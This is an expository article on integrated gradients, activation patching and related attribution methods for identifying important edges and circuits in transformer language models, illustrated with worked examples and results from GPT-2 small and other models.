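# Integrated gradients and gradient-based attribution for finding important connections in neural networks

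## What it means to call a connection important

An attribution is the amount of a change in a neural network's output that is credited to one input, component or connection. Integrated gradients, the best-known gradient-based attribution method, dates from 2017 and was first applied to inputs, such as the pixels that led a classifier to label a photograph a dog. Since 2023 researchers have applied the same idea inside language models to find the few connections, among tens of thousands or even millions, that are responsible for a particular behaviour.

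"Important" needs a definition that an experiment can test. The usual definition is causal, so a connection is important to a behaviour if changing what passes along it changes the behaviour.

### The network as a function and as a graph

A trained network is a function that takes in a list of numbers and returns another list. A language model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. It then returns one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the model assigns a higher probability to that token coming next.

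Take a single number from that output and call it $f(x)$, where $x$ is the input. The gradient of $f$ is the list of its slopes, one for each number in $x$: how fast the output rises when that number rises a little and all the others stay put. For a small change $\Delta x$,

$$f(x + \Delta x) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta x.$$

One backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all the inputs and for the quantities computed along the way, using at most as much compute as a few ordinary runs. But a slope describes the function at only one point, so it may not predict the effect of a larger change, such as swapping one word of a sentence for another.

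The function view hides the machinery. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how these components communicate. They share a running total, the residual stream, which starts out as the embeddings. Every head and every MLP takes the stream as its input and adds its own output back in. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the rule for layer $\ell$:

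$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the layer's attention heads but before its MLP. Unrolled, the rule makes the stream at any depth equal to the embeddings plus the outputs of all components so far.

That sum is what makes a graph of the whole thing possible. An MLP in layer 9 takes in the output of a head in layer 2 directly, as one term of the total, and no component in between has to pass it on. So let each head and each MLP be a node, add a node for the embeddings and one for the logits, and draw an edge from every node to every later one. If $z_u$ is the output of node $u$, the input to node $v$ is

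$$\sum_{u \text{ before } v} z_u,$$

and the edge from $u$ to $v$ is simply the term $z_u$ in the sum that $v$ takes in. No wire in the software corresponds to it, since the running model keeps only the total. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each component takes it in. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their main account, and the picture above does too.)

The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, but one can also split an MLP into its neurons or give each component a separate node at every token position. This makes the graph more detailed and much larger.

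### A pair of inputs and a metric

A model processes many features of a sentence at once, such as its language, whether a verb is due, and whether the subject is plural. To study one of these, researchers compare two inputs that differ only in that feature. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses subject-verb agreement as its running example. The clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", which a competent model continues with "are". The corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by "is". The comparison excludes components that respond only to what the two inputs share. For example, a component that only detects that the text is English has nearly the same output on both, so exchanging one output for the other has little effect.

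The behaviour also has to be expressed as a single number, the metric. In this example, it can be the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". In their experiments, Hanna and colleagues add up the probabilities of all verbs that agree with the subject and subtract the probabilities of those that do not. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, averages 0.16 on this metric for the clean inputs and −0.16 for the corrupted ones.

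Both choices affect the result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which should be completed with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that process the landmark. If the prompt is instead compared with its Italian translation, the method identifies the components that register the language, but it may miss those that recall the fact because both prompts use them.

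In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend the logit difference as the metric, meaning the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Each component adds its output to the residual stream and so adds a fairly definite amount to the logit difference, whereas its effect on a probability depends on the probability's current value. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Hanna and colleagues still use probabilities for subject-verb agreement because many verbs are correct there, and summing probabilities across words is meaningful, unlike summing logits.

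### Activation patching

With a pair and a metric in hand, the test of a component is direct. An activation is any value the network computes on the way to its output, and activation patching replaces one activation with its value from the other input of the pair:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and save the output of every node.
2. Run it on the clean input and note the metric.
3. Run it on the clean input again, but at the chosen place insert the saved corrupted value, and let the model compute everything downstream afresh.
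4. Subtract the metric of step 2 from that of step 3. The difference is the patch effect.

Replacing the value at a node affects all later nodes. Replacing it only on the edge from $u$ to $v$ directly changes just the sum that $v$ takes in, where the corrupted value $z'_u$ replaces $z_u$. Every other node still receives the clean $z_u$, though the change may affect it indirectly through $v$.

The procedure also runs the other way, with clean values inserted into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two directions as symmetric. Putting corrupted values into the clean run shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean values into the corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. Suppose a late head favours "are" only if two earlier heads, A and B, both mark the subject as plural. Corrupting either one in the clean run breaks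 the behaviour, but restoring only A in the corrupted run does not bring it back, because B is still wrong. Now suppose that either head is enough. Corrupting only A in the clean run then has no effect, because B still marks the subject as plural, while restoring only A in the corrupted run brings the plural verb back. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss A and B in one of these two networks.

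Both arrangements occur in real networks. Components that depend on one another are found throughout a layered network, and researchers have found "backup" heads that take over when the usual head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so patching would show the original head at less than a third of its normal contribution. Patching late nodes can also mislead. A clean value inserted near the end of the network already includes the effects of the clean nodes before it, so it may restore the answer by itself while those earlier nodes appear to contribute nothing.

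Even so, activation patching is the standard against which researchers judge methods that need less computation, and Hanna and colleagues call its scores the ground truth that gradient methods try to approximate. Patching has this status because it makes the change and measures the outcome directly. It also inserts values that the model produces on sensible text, unlike the older practices of setting an activation to zero or adding random noise. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers in which GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect was two to five times as high when they added noise to the subject's embeddings as when they substituted another subject. They suspect that noise partly breaks the model's normal workings.

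Still, a patch effect is exact only for one pair of inputs (or an average over many), one metric, one direction of patching, and a change to one part while the rest is left alone.

### Circuits and faithfulness

To explain how a model does a task, researchers need more than a list of important edges. They look for a circuit, a subgraph of nodes and edges that runs from the inputs to the logits and carries out the behaviour on its own. Hanna and colleagues require the circuit to be the smallest such subgraph.

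The test of a proposed circuit is patching on a grand scale. Run the model on the clean input, but give every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value. If $i_{uv}$ is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other, node $v$ now receives

$$\sum_{u \text{ before } v} \big( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \big),$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in this partly corrupted run. A circuit is faithful to the extent that the model's performance survives. Since metrics come in different units, Hanna and colleagues normalise the result:

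$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

Here $m$ is the metric with only the circuit intact, $b$ is the whole model's metric on the clean input, and $b'$ is its metric on the corrupted input. A circuit with no edges scores 0 and the complete model scores 1.

Suppose the metric is a logit difference, with $b = 4$ and $b' = -2$, so its values on the two inputs differ by 6. A circuit with $m = 3.1$ has a faithfulness of $5.1/6 = 0.85$, the level Hanna and colleagues aim for, using 1 to 2 per cent of the edges. A circuit with $m = 1$ still gives the right answer the higher logit, but scores only 0.5. One with $m = 0$ gives both answers equal logits, but still scores 0.33. Real models do contain components that push towards the wrong answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can score above 1. For example, $m = 4.6$ gives 1.1.

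A faithfulness score near 1 does not prove that the circuit contains everything relevant, because omitted parts with opposing effects can cancel out. The score also depends on how it is computed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, seemingly reasonable changes to the procedure often shift the score significantly.

### The price of testing edges one at a time

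GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. It is tiny by today's standards, but its graph has 32,491 edges. This total counts three inputs for each head: the query and key, which determine the positions it draws on, and the value, which determines what it carries over from them. Of the edges, 31,320 run into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits.

Patching needs a separate run for each edge, so one pair of inputs takes more than 32,000 runs, and a thousand pairs take over 32 million. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the work, but their algorithm, ACDC, still needs a run for each edge it tests. ACDC starts at the output and moves backwards. At each node, it corrupts one incoming edge at a time and reruns the model. If the output probabilities change by less than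 a set threshold, it permanently removes the edge before testing the next. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

The computation needed to patch every edge grows quickly with model size, because the number of edges rises roughly with the square of the number of nodes and each run also takes more computation. Qwen3 4B, one of the models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), has 1,188 heads and MLPs, which gives about two million edges when counted as for GPT-2 small. Using separate nodes for each token position adds more edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports an average of about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B on prompts of a single type. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger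 and colleagues, 2025), which compared circuit-finding methods, ran exact edge patching on GPT-2 small and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, but left it out for models with 2 and 8 billion because the running time was intractable. Gradients are appealing because a single backward pass gives the slope of the metric at every node, even though they only estimate what patching measures.

An estimate of an edge's importance can address either of two questions. The first is how to divide a total change among its causes. In the invented example, the metric changes by 6 between the corrupted and the clean input, so the edges' shares must add up to 6. Integrated gradients are designed for this division. The second question is what would happen if one edge alone took its corrupted value while the rest of the network started from its clean state. Activation patching measures this by experiment,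 and the effects it finds need not add up to 6, because components can depend on each other or compensate for each other.

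## How integrated gradients work

The simplest way to divide a change in a network's output among its inputs uses the gradient. Each input's share is its slope times the difference between its value and its baseline, the reference value from which the change starts. Researchers call this "gradient times input" because the baseline is often zero. For a linear function, the shares add up to exactly the change in output.

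For other functions the method can fail even when there is only one input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. (Many networks apply this function at every hidden unit.) The output rises in step with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. Nothing but $x$ has changed, so $x$ should get all the credit. But the slope at $x = 2$ is 0, and gradient times input gives $2 \times 0 = 0$.

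The flat part of such a function is a region of saturation. Large networks saturate too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened thirty random photographs from black and recorded an image classifier's score for each photograph's top label. The score levelled off for every photograph, usually at about a fifth of full brightness. The final softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, was not the only cause, since the logits levelled off too. In a photograph of a reflex camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas did not change the label and raised its score from 0.994 to 0.997.

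### The formula

Integrated gradients replace the slope at the input with the average slope on the way there. Let $x$ be the input, $x'$ the baseline, and $x_i$ one of the numbers in $x$. The attribution to $x_i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is a black image, $\alpha = 0.25$ gives the photograph at a quarter of its brightness. The partial derivative is the slope for $x_i$ at that point. Since the interval has length 1, the integral is the average of these slopes. The factor in front is the distance $x_i$ has moved from its baseline, so an input that equals its baseline gets an attribution of 0.

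In the ReLU example, the path is $x = 2\alpha$. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. The distance from the baseline to the input is 2, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the change in the output.

The formula comes from economics. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing the cost of a joint project among its users. For example, several towns might share a water system whose cost depends on how much water each town wants. The method increases all the demands together, in proportion, from zero to their actual levels, and calculates at each stage what one more unit for a given town would add to the cost. The town's bill is its demand times the average of these marginal costs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the Aumann–Shapley charge for a general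 reference point, which is the same expression as the one above.

### Why the attributions add up

The towns' bills cover the cost exactly, and for the same reason the attributions add up to the change in the network's output. This property is completeness. To derive it, follow the output along the path:

$$g(\alpha) = f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big), \qquad g(0) = f(x'), \qquad g(1) = f(x).$$

Each input moves at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$ as $\alpha$ grows. By the chain rule, the output therefore changes at the rate

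$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating a rate of change gives the total change. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x).$$

A ReLU has no derivative at zero, but this doesn't affect integrated gradients if the path crosses such kinks only at isolated points, which add nothing to the integral.

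Completeness also makes it possible to group inputs. A token's embedding contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a separate attribution for each would mean little to a reader. Summing the attributions within an embedding gives a single attribution for the token, and the token attributions still sum to the total change in the output.

### Computing the integral

For an ordinary network there is no practical formula for the integral, so researchers approximate it with a sum:

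1. Choose $m$ evenly spaced values of $\alpha$, such as $1/m, 2/m, \ldots, 1$.
2. For each value, form the blended input $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ and compute the gradient there with one forward and one backward pass.
3. Average the $m$ gradients, separately for each input $x_i$.
4. Multiply each average by $x_i - x'_i$.
5. Add up the attributions and compare the sum with $f(x) - f(x')$.

In the ReLU example, five steps with points at their right-hand ends ($x = 0.4$, $0.8$, $1.2$, $1.6$ and $2$) give slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.4, so the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. Four steps with points in the middle ($x = 0.25$, $0.75$, $1.25$ and $1.75$) give slopes of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The attribution is then exactly 1, partly because the kink happens to fall on the boundary between the second and third steps.

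The comparison in step 5 takes very little compute, and it would have revealed the error of 0.2 in the first calculation. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* that the gap found by this comparison always equals the error in the numerical integral of $g'$, the sum over all inputs. The individual attributions can have larger errors than this gap. If the true values are 3 and 1 and the computed ones are 3.5 and 0.5, the sum is still 4, although each attribution is off by 0.5. Swain and Singhi (2024) therefore treat the gap as a lower bound on the true error in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*.

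Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the true change, and they advise using more steps if the check fails. For a translation system, which was highly nonlinear, they needed 100 to 1,000. Swain and Singhi measured the gap for the image classifier InceptionV3 on about 40,000 photographs. With evenly spaced points, its average size relative to the true change was:

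| Steps | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 16 | 71% |
| 32 | 37% |
| 64 | 17% |
| 128 | 7% |

Even 128 steps did not meet the 5 per cent target on average. The gap roughly halves with each doubling, or does a little better, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the same halving for a variant of the method. The number of steps needed varies a great deal between applications, however. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which applies a related integral to whole pathways through a network, the gap was already below 1 per cent at 8 steps on images of the digit 3. At the other extreme, *XU-RS* (2026) attributes a language model's output to its prompt with 512 points for most baselines and 2,048 for a few. (Circuit finding usually makes do with far fewer, for reasons that come up later.)

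Placing the points better can save some of this work. The sum is least accurate where the slopes change quickly, which for InceptionV3 is at about a tenth of full brightness, where the picture first becomes recognisable to the network. Swain and Singhi estimated how quickly the slopes change from 200 photographs and used the estimates to place the points. This cut the gap at 16 steps from 71 to 40 per cent, but made almost no difference at 128 steps.

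Feng and colleagues remove the numerical error by using a network that contains only linear operations and squares, which makes its output a polynomial in its inputs. Each block at most doubles the degree, so with four blocks the output has degree at most 16 and its slopes have degree at most 15. Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly with $m$ well-chosen points, so 8 points are enough. This approach does not work for existing networks with ReLUs or a softmax.

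### The axioms

Attributions are hard to test because nobody knows the correct ones. One common test is to remove the highest-scoring pixels and see how far the network's score falls. Integrated gradients did better than plain gradients on such a test in 2016, when Sundararajan and colleagues removed up to 5,000 pixels from each of 150 images. But they warned that an image with pixels removed is unlike the images the network was trained on, and the score may fall for that reason alone. In the 2017 paper they therefore argued from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method should have.

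**Sensitivity** requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one variable and produce different outputs, that variable gets a non-zero attribution. Gradient times input breaks this rule in the ReLU example. Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two older methods, also break it. They discard negative signals when propagating back through a ReLU, so an input that can only lower the output may get an attribution of 0. Integrated gradients satisfy sensitivity because of completeness, which means that when only one variable differs, the whole change in output is attributed to it.

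**Dummy**, the converse requirement, is that a variable gets an attribution of 0 if the function does not depend on it. Splitting the change in output equally among all inputs would violate this, even though the shares would add up to the total. Integrated gradients satisfy it because the slope for such a variable is 0 everywhere on the path.

**Linearity** means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. Saliency maps that use the absolute value of the gradient lack this property. For $3x$ and $-2x$ they give $x$ scores of 3 and 2, but for the sum of the two functions, which is $x$, they give 1 rather than the 5 that linearity requires. Linearity is convenient when the metric is a logit difference, because one can compute the attributions for each logit separately and subtract them.

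**Implementation invariance** requires two networks that give the same output for every input to get the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently. Training may produce either network, depending on its random starting point, and Sundararajan and colleagues see no reason why the attributions should depend on which one it produces. Gradients satisfy this axiom because they depend only on the function the network computes, so integrated gradients satisfy it too.

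Two well-known methods fail this last test, according to the 2017 paper. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on the input with those on the baseline. At each hidden unit it replaces the slope with a ratio, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, and then multiplies these ratios backwards through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and passes it back one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it fed forward. The counterexample in the paper consists of these two networks:

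$$A(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

$$B(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

If $x_1$ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. If $x_1$ is less than 1, neither expression is positive and both networks return 0. So $A$ and $B$ are the same function. Now take the input $(3, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, between which the output rises from 0 to 1:

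| Method | Network $A$: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Network $B$: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

In $A$, the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT uses a ratio of 0.5. In $B$, the input and output of the outer ReLU both go from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. But on the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 1)$, the input in $B$ first dips below zero and turns positive only halfway along. DeepLIFT uses only the values at the two ends, so the dip doesn't affect its ratio. Integrated gradients account for the dip because the slopes are 0 until the halfway point.

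The problem arises because the chain rule holds for slopes at a point but generally not for ratios over a finite distance. The 2017 paper illustrates this with an inequality that is actually an equality, since its terms cancel. A conflict requires at least two inputs. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes DeepLIFT's standard rule as integrated gradients applied one layer at a time, which explains why its attributions depend on how a designer arranges the layers.

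Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show that ε-LRP, a common version of LRP, is the same as gradient times input if all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. In such networks ε-LRP is therefore implementation invariant, so the earlier criticism of LRP does not apply, but it also gives an attribution of 0 to an input that has saturated, the problem described at the start.

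DeepLIFT needs only a single backward pass, and Ancona and colleagues found that it is often a good approximation to integrated gradients in practice. The approximation fails when a network multiplies activations together. Their example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $(3, 1)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the output changes by 2, but their formulation of DeepLIFT attributes 2 to each input, for a total of 4. Integrated gradients attribute $4/3$ to $x_1$ and $2/3$ to $x_2$, which sum to 2. This matters for language models because every attention head multiplies the values it moves by its attention weights.

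Methods that integrate gradients along other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy these axioms. A theorem by Eric Friedman, discussed below with the choice of path and baseline, shows how far the axioms limit the possible methods.

### Saturated stretches of the path

Averaging gradients along the path solves the problem of a flat output at the input if the output changes somewhere along the path. If the whole path lies on a plateau, every attribution is 0. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) counts this as a failure, since a small step off the plateau might still change the output. The zeros still satisfy completeness, though, because there is no change in output to attribute.

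More often the path starts on a slope, where the output is changing, and ends on a plateau. One would expect most of the attribution to come from the slope. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, using 2,500 photographs and three image classifiers. They split each path at the point where the logit first passed 90 per cent of its total rise, and computed the attributions from the two parts separately. On average, the split came at $\alpha = 0.28$ for Inception-v3, 0.38 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for VGG-19.

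The saturated second part accounts for only a tenth of the rise, but the total size of its attributions, ignoring signs, was on average 2.5 times that of the first part's for Inception-v3 and 1.8 times for the other two networks. The full attributions were also more similar to the second part's. For Inception-v3, their cosine similarity (1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.88 with the second part's attributions and 0.63 with the first part's.

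This is consistent with completeness, which fixes only the sum of the attributions. Suppose that on the flat stretch one pixel gets +5 and another gets −4.9. The output rises by only 0.1, but both pixels have large scores. The output can be flat along the path but steep in other directions. *IDGI* (2023) similarly argues that part of each step in the sum runs in a direction that leaves the output unchanged, and that this part adds noise to the attributions.

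Miglani and colleagues proposed Left IG, which integrates over only the first part of the path. Its attributions add up to 90 per cent of the change in the network's output. To test it, they removed pixels in order of attribution, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves of the network's output. Left IG widened this gap by 11 to 17 per cent compared with the full method. Its attributions also changed 5 to 16 per cent less when they added slight noise to the image.

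These gains are modest and have been shown only for image classifiers, on a test with the same weakness as other pixel-removal tests. Left IG also measures something slightly different from ordinary integrated gradients. The path in these experiments starts from a grey image and gradually adds contrast until it reaches the photograph. Left IG is mathematically the same as ordinary integrated gradients applied to a lower-contrast copy of the photograph, the first image on the path where the network's output has made 90 per cent of its rise. The explanation therefore leaves out how the network responds to the remaining contrast.

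Researchers disagree about which end of the path has less reliable gradients. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives less weight to gradients near the baseline, on the assumption that noise builds up early in the path. Left IG keeps those gradients and discards the ones near the input. With any variant, it is sensible to follow Miglani and colleagues' advice to plot the output and the size of the gradient along the path before relying on the total.

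The choice of output also affects how much the saturated stretch of the path contributes. The experiments above used logits. When the output is a probability $p$, the softmax multiplies the gradient of the answer's own logit by $p(1 - p)$. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the saturated stretch contributes very little when the network ends up confident. If $p$ levels off at a middling value, the factor remains large and the stretch still contributes. *EAP-GP* (2025) addresses saturation in circuit finding, where the path runs between a corrupted and a clean prompt.

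## What adding up to the total does and does not guarantee

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so a method that satisfies it can still credit the wrong component. If three components together produce a change of 6, attributions of 3, 2 and 1 add up to that total, but so do 0, 0 and 6.

A complete method can still be arbitrary. For example, one method switches the variables one at a time, in any chosen order, from their baseline values to their actual ones, and attributes to each variable the resulting change in the output. The changes add up to the total in any order, but each variable's share can depend on the order. For $f(z_1, z_2) = z_1 z_2$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 1)$, switching $z_1$ first changes nothing, so $z_1$ gets 0 and $z_2$ gets 1. Switching $z_2$ first reverses these attributions.

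*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes a standard remedy, the Shapley value, which averages a variable's contribution over all possible orders of the variables. Here it gives each variable 1/2.

Integrated gradients can produce large attributions that cancel, even when the computation is exact. Consider

$$f(z_1, z_2) = z_1 + 30\, z_1 (1 - z_1)(z_1 - z_2),$$

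again with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 1)$. The second term is zero whenever $z_1$ is 0 or 1. So if each variable takes only its baseline or its actual value, the output is simply $z_1$, and patching $z_2$ has no effect in either direction. But the path also passes through the values in between. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ the slopes are $1 + 30\alpha(1 - \alpha)$ for $z_1$ and $-30\alpha(1 - \alpha)$ for $z_2$. Since $\alpha(1 - \alpha)$ averages 1/6 along the path, the attributions are 6 and −5. They add up to 1, as they should, but they suggest that $z_2$ strongly opposes the output. This function is contrived, though the large attributions that Miglani and colleagues found on saturated stretches of the path in image classifiers cancel in a similar way.

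### Why patch effects do not add up

The conflict between completeness and activation patching appears in even simpler functions. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ stand for two components, with 1 for a clean activation and 0 for a corrupted one. Three ways of combining them are

- AND: $z_1 z_2$, which needs both components;
- OR: $z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$, for which either component is enough;
- the average: $(z_1 + z_2)/2$, to which each component contributes separately.

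All three give 1 when both components are clean and 0 when both are corrupted. The table shows each component's result, which is the same for $z_1$ and $z_2$.

| | Loss if corrupted alone | Gain if restored alone | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Question answered | Does the output need this component when the other is clean? | Can this component raise the output when the other is corrupted? | What share of the total change goes to this component? |

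For AND, the two losses sum to 2, although the output can only fall by 1. For OR, they sum to 0. The discrepancy is a measure of interaction, the dependence of one variable's effect on the value of the other. Define

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0),$$

which is the effect of $z_1$ when $z_2$ is clean minus its effect when $z_2$ is corrupted. If $T$ is the total change, a little algebra shows that the two losses always sum to $T + I$ and the two gains to $T - I$. The value of $I$ is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. So when two variables interact, a complete method cannot reproduce the patch effects in either direction.

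Integrated gradients give each variable 1/2 because the slope along the path is $\alpha$ for AND and $1 - \alpha$ for OR, and both average 1/2. Any complete method that treats the two variables alike must give the same answer. This divides the credit reasonably, but it does not predict the result of patching or distinguish an essential component from one that has a backup.

With two variables, averaging the loss and the gain also gives 1/2, which is the Shapley value. This does not work for larger groups. If an output needs three components, corrupting any one lowers the output by 1 and restoring any one alone raises it by 0, so each average is 1/2 and they sum to 1.5 instead of 1. Integrated gradients give each component 1/3.

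### Logic gates in a language model

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small. They classified a node's incoming edges by how they combine. In an AND gate the node needs all the edges, in an OR gate any one of them is enough, and in an ADDER gate each contributes independently. Most circuit-finding methods only insert corrupted values into the clean run, which can find all the AND and ADDER edges but not all the OR edges. Inserting clean values into the corrupted run finds the OR and ADDER edges but misses some or all of the AND edges.

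Search methods differ in how many edges of an OR gate they miss. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, removes the first edge it tests because corrupting it has no effect. The other edge is then indispensable and is kept, so the order of testing determines which edge survives. Edge pruning, which learns by optimisation which edges to keep, also keeps only one, since a second would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the patch effects from a gradient, misses both because it scores each edge with the others still in place.

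Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. A final function of their sum $x$ implements the gate: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ for AND and $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ for OR. The OR function is the saturating function from the previous section, so redundancy between components is a form of saturation. With both heads active, $x = 2$ and the slope of the OR function is 0, so a gradient at the clean input gives both heads a score of 0.

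To fix this, they patch in both directions and add the effects. For EAP, this means adding the gradient estimates from the clean and corrupted runs. Apart from a factor of two, the result is a coarse version of integrated gradients that uses only the two ends of the path. To tell the gates apart, they build a separate circuit for each direction, with the same number of edges in each. They label an edge ADDER if it appears in both circuits, AND if it appears only in the circuit found by inserting corrupted values, and OR if it appears only in the other.

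They checked the labels on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They removed one or two edges with the same label from the same receiving node and measured the change in the output probabilities. As the labels predict, removing a second AND edge made little further difference, while removing a second ADDER edge made a large difference. Removing a single OR edge also had little effect, but this is weaker evidence because the method selects OR edges partly for having little effect when removed alone.

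In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues tested circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on this task and two others. Removing a whole circuit from the model reduced performance more when the circuit had been found using both directions than when it had been found only by inserting corrupted values. The difference was largest for EAP. Circuits found using both directions also varied less between random seeds. For 1,000-edge circuits on the Mary-and-John task, using both directions lowered the average number of differing edges between two circuits by about 22 for ACDC, 90 for edge pruning and 5 for EAP.

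Faithfulness improved clearly only for EAP. It hardly changed for the other two methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones.

The gates seem to correspond to something in the model. In the Mary-and-John circuit, AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions. For example, one type of head needs input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that track the previous word. OR gates mostly combine heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

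The proportions of the gates are less informative. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, whereas EAP and edge pruning found far fewer OR edges, so the counts partly reflect the search method. If one of the two circuits is much larger, the comparison also mislabels many of its extra ADDER edges as AND or OR. The gates are themselves an idealisation, because activations vary continuously and two edges can be partly redundant.

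### Circuit completeness is a different property

In the title of Chen and colleagues' paper, completeness means that a circuit leaves out no component that matters to the behaviour. Attributions are complete in a different sense, which is that they add up to the total change. Neither property implies the other. In the OR example, attributions of 1 and 0 add up to the total, but a circuit containing only $z_1$ leaves out $z_2$. The gains from restoring each component on its own add up to twice the total, but a circuit of all components with a gain includes both $z_1$ and $z_2$.

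Faithfulness does not reveal the missing component, since $z_1$ alone is enough to produce the full output. The original definition of circuit completeness, which Chen and colleagues trace to the first study of the Mary-and-John circuit, requires the circuit and the whole model to behave alike after any subset of the circuit's parts is removed. The number of subsets doubles with every added part, so nobody can test them all in a large circuit. Chen and colleagues instead remove the entire circuit and measure how far the model's performance falls.

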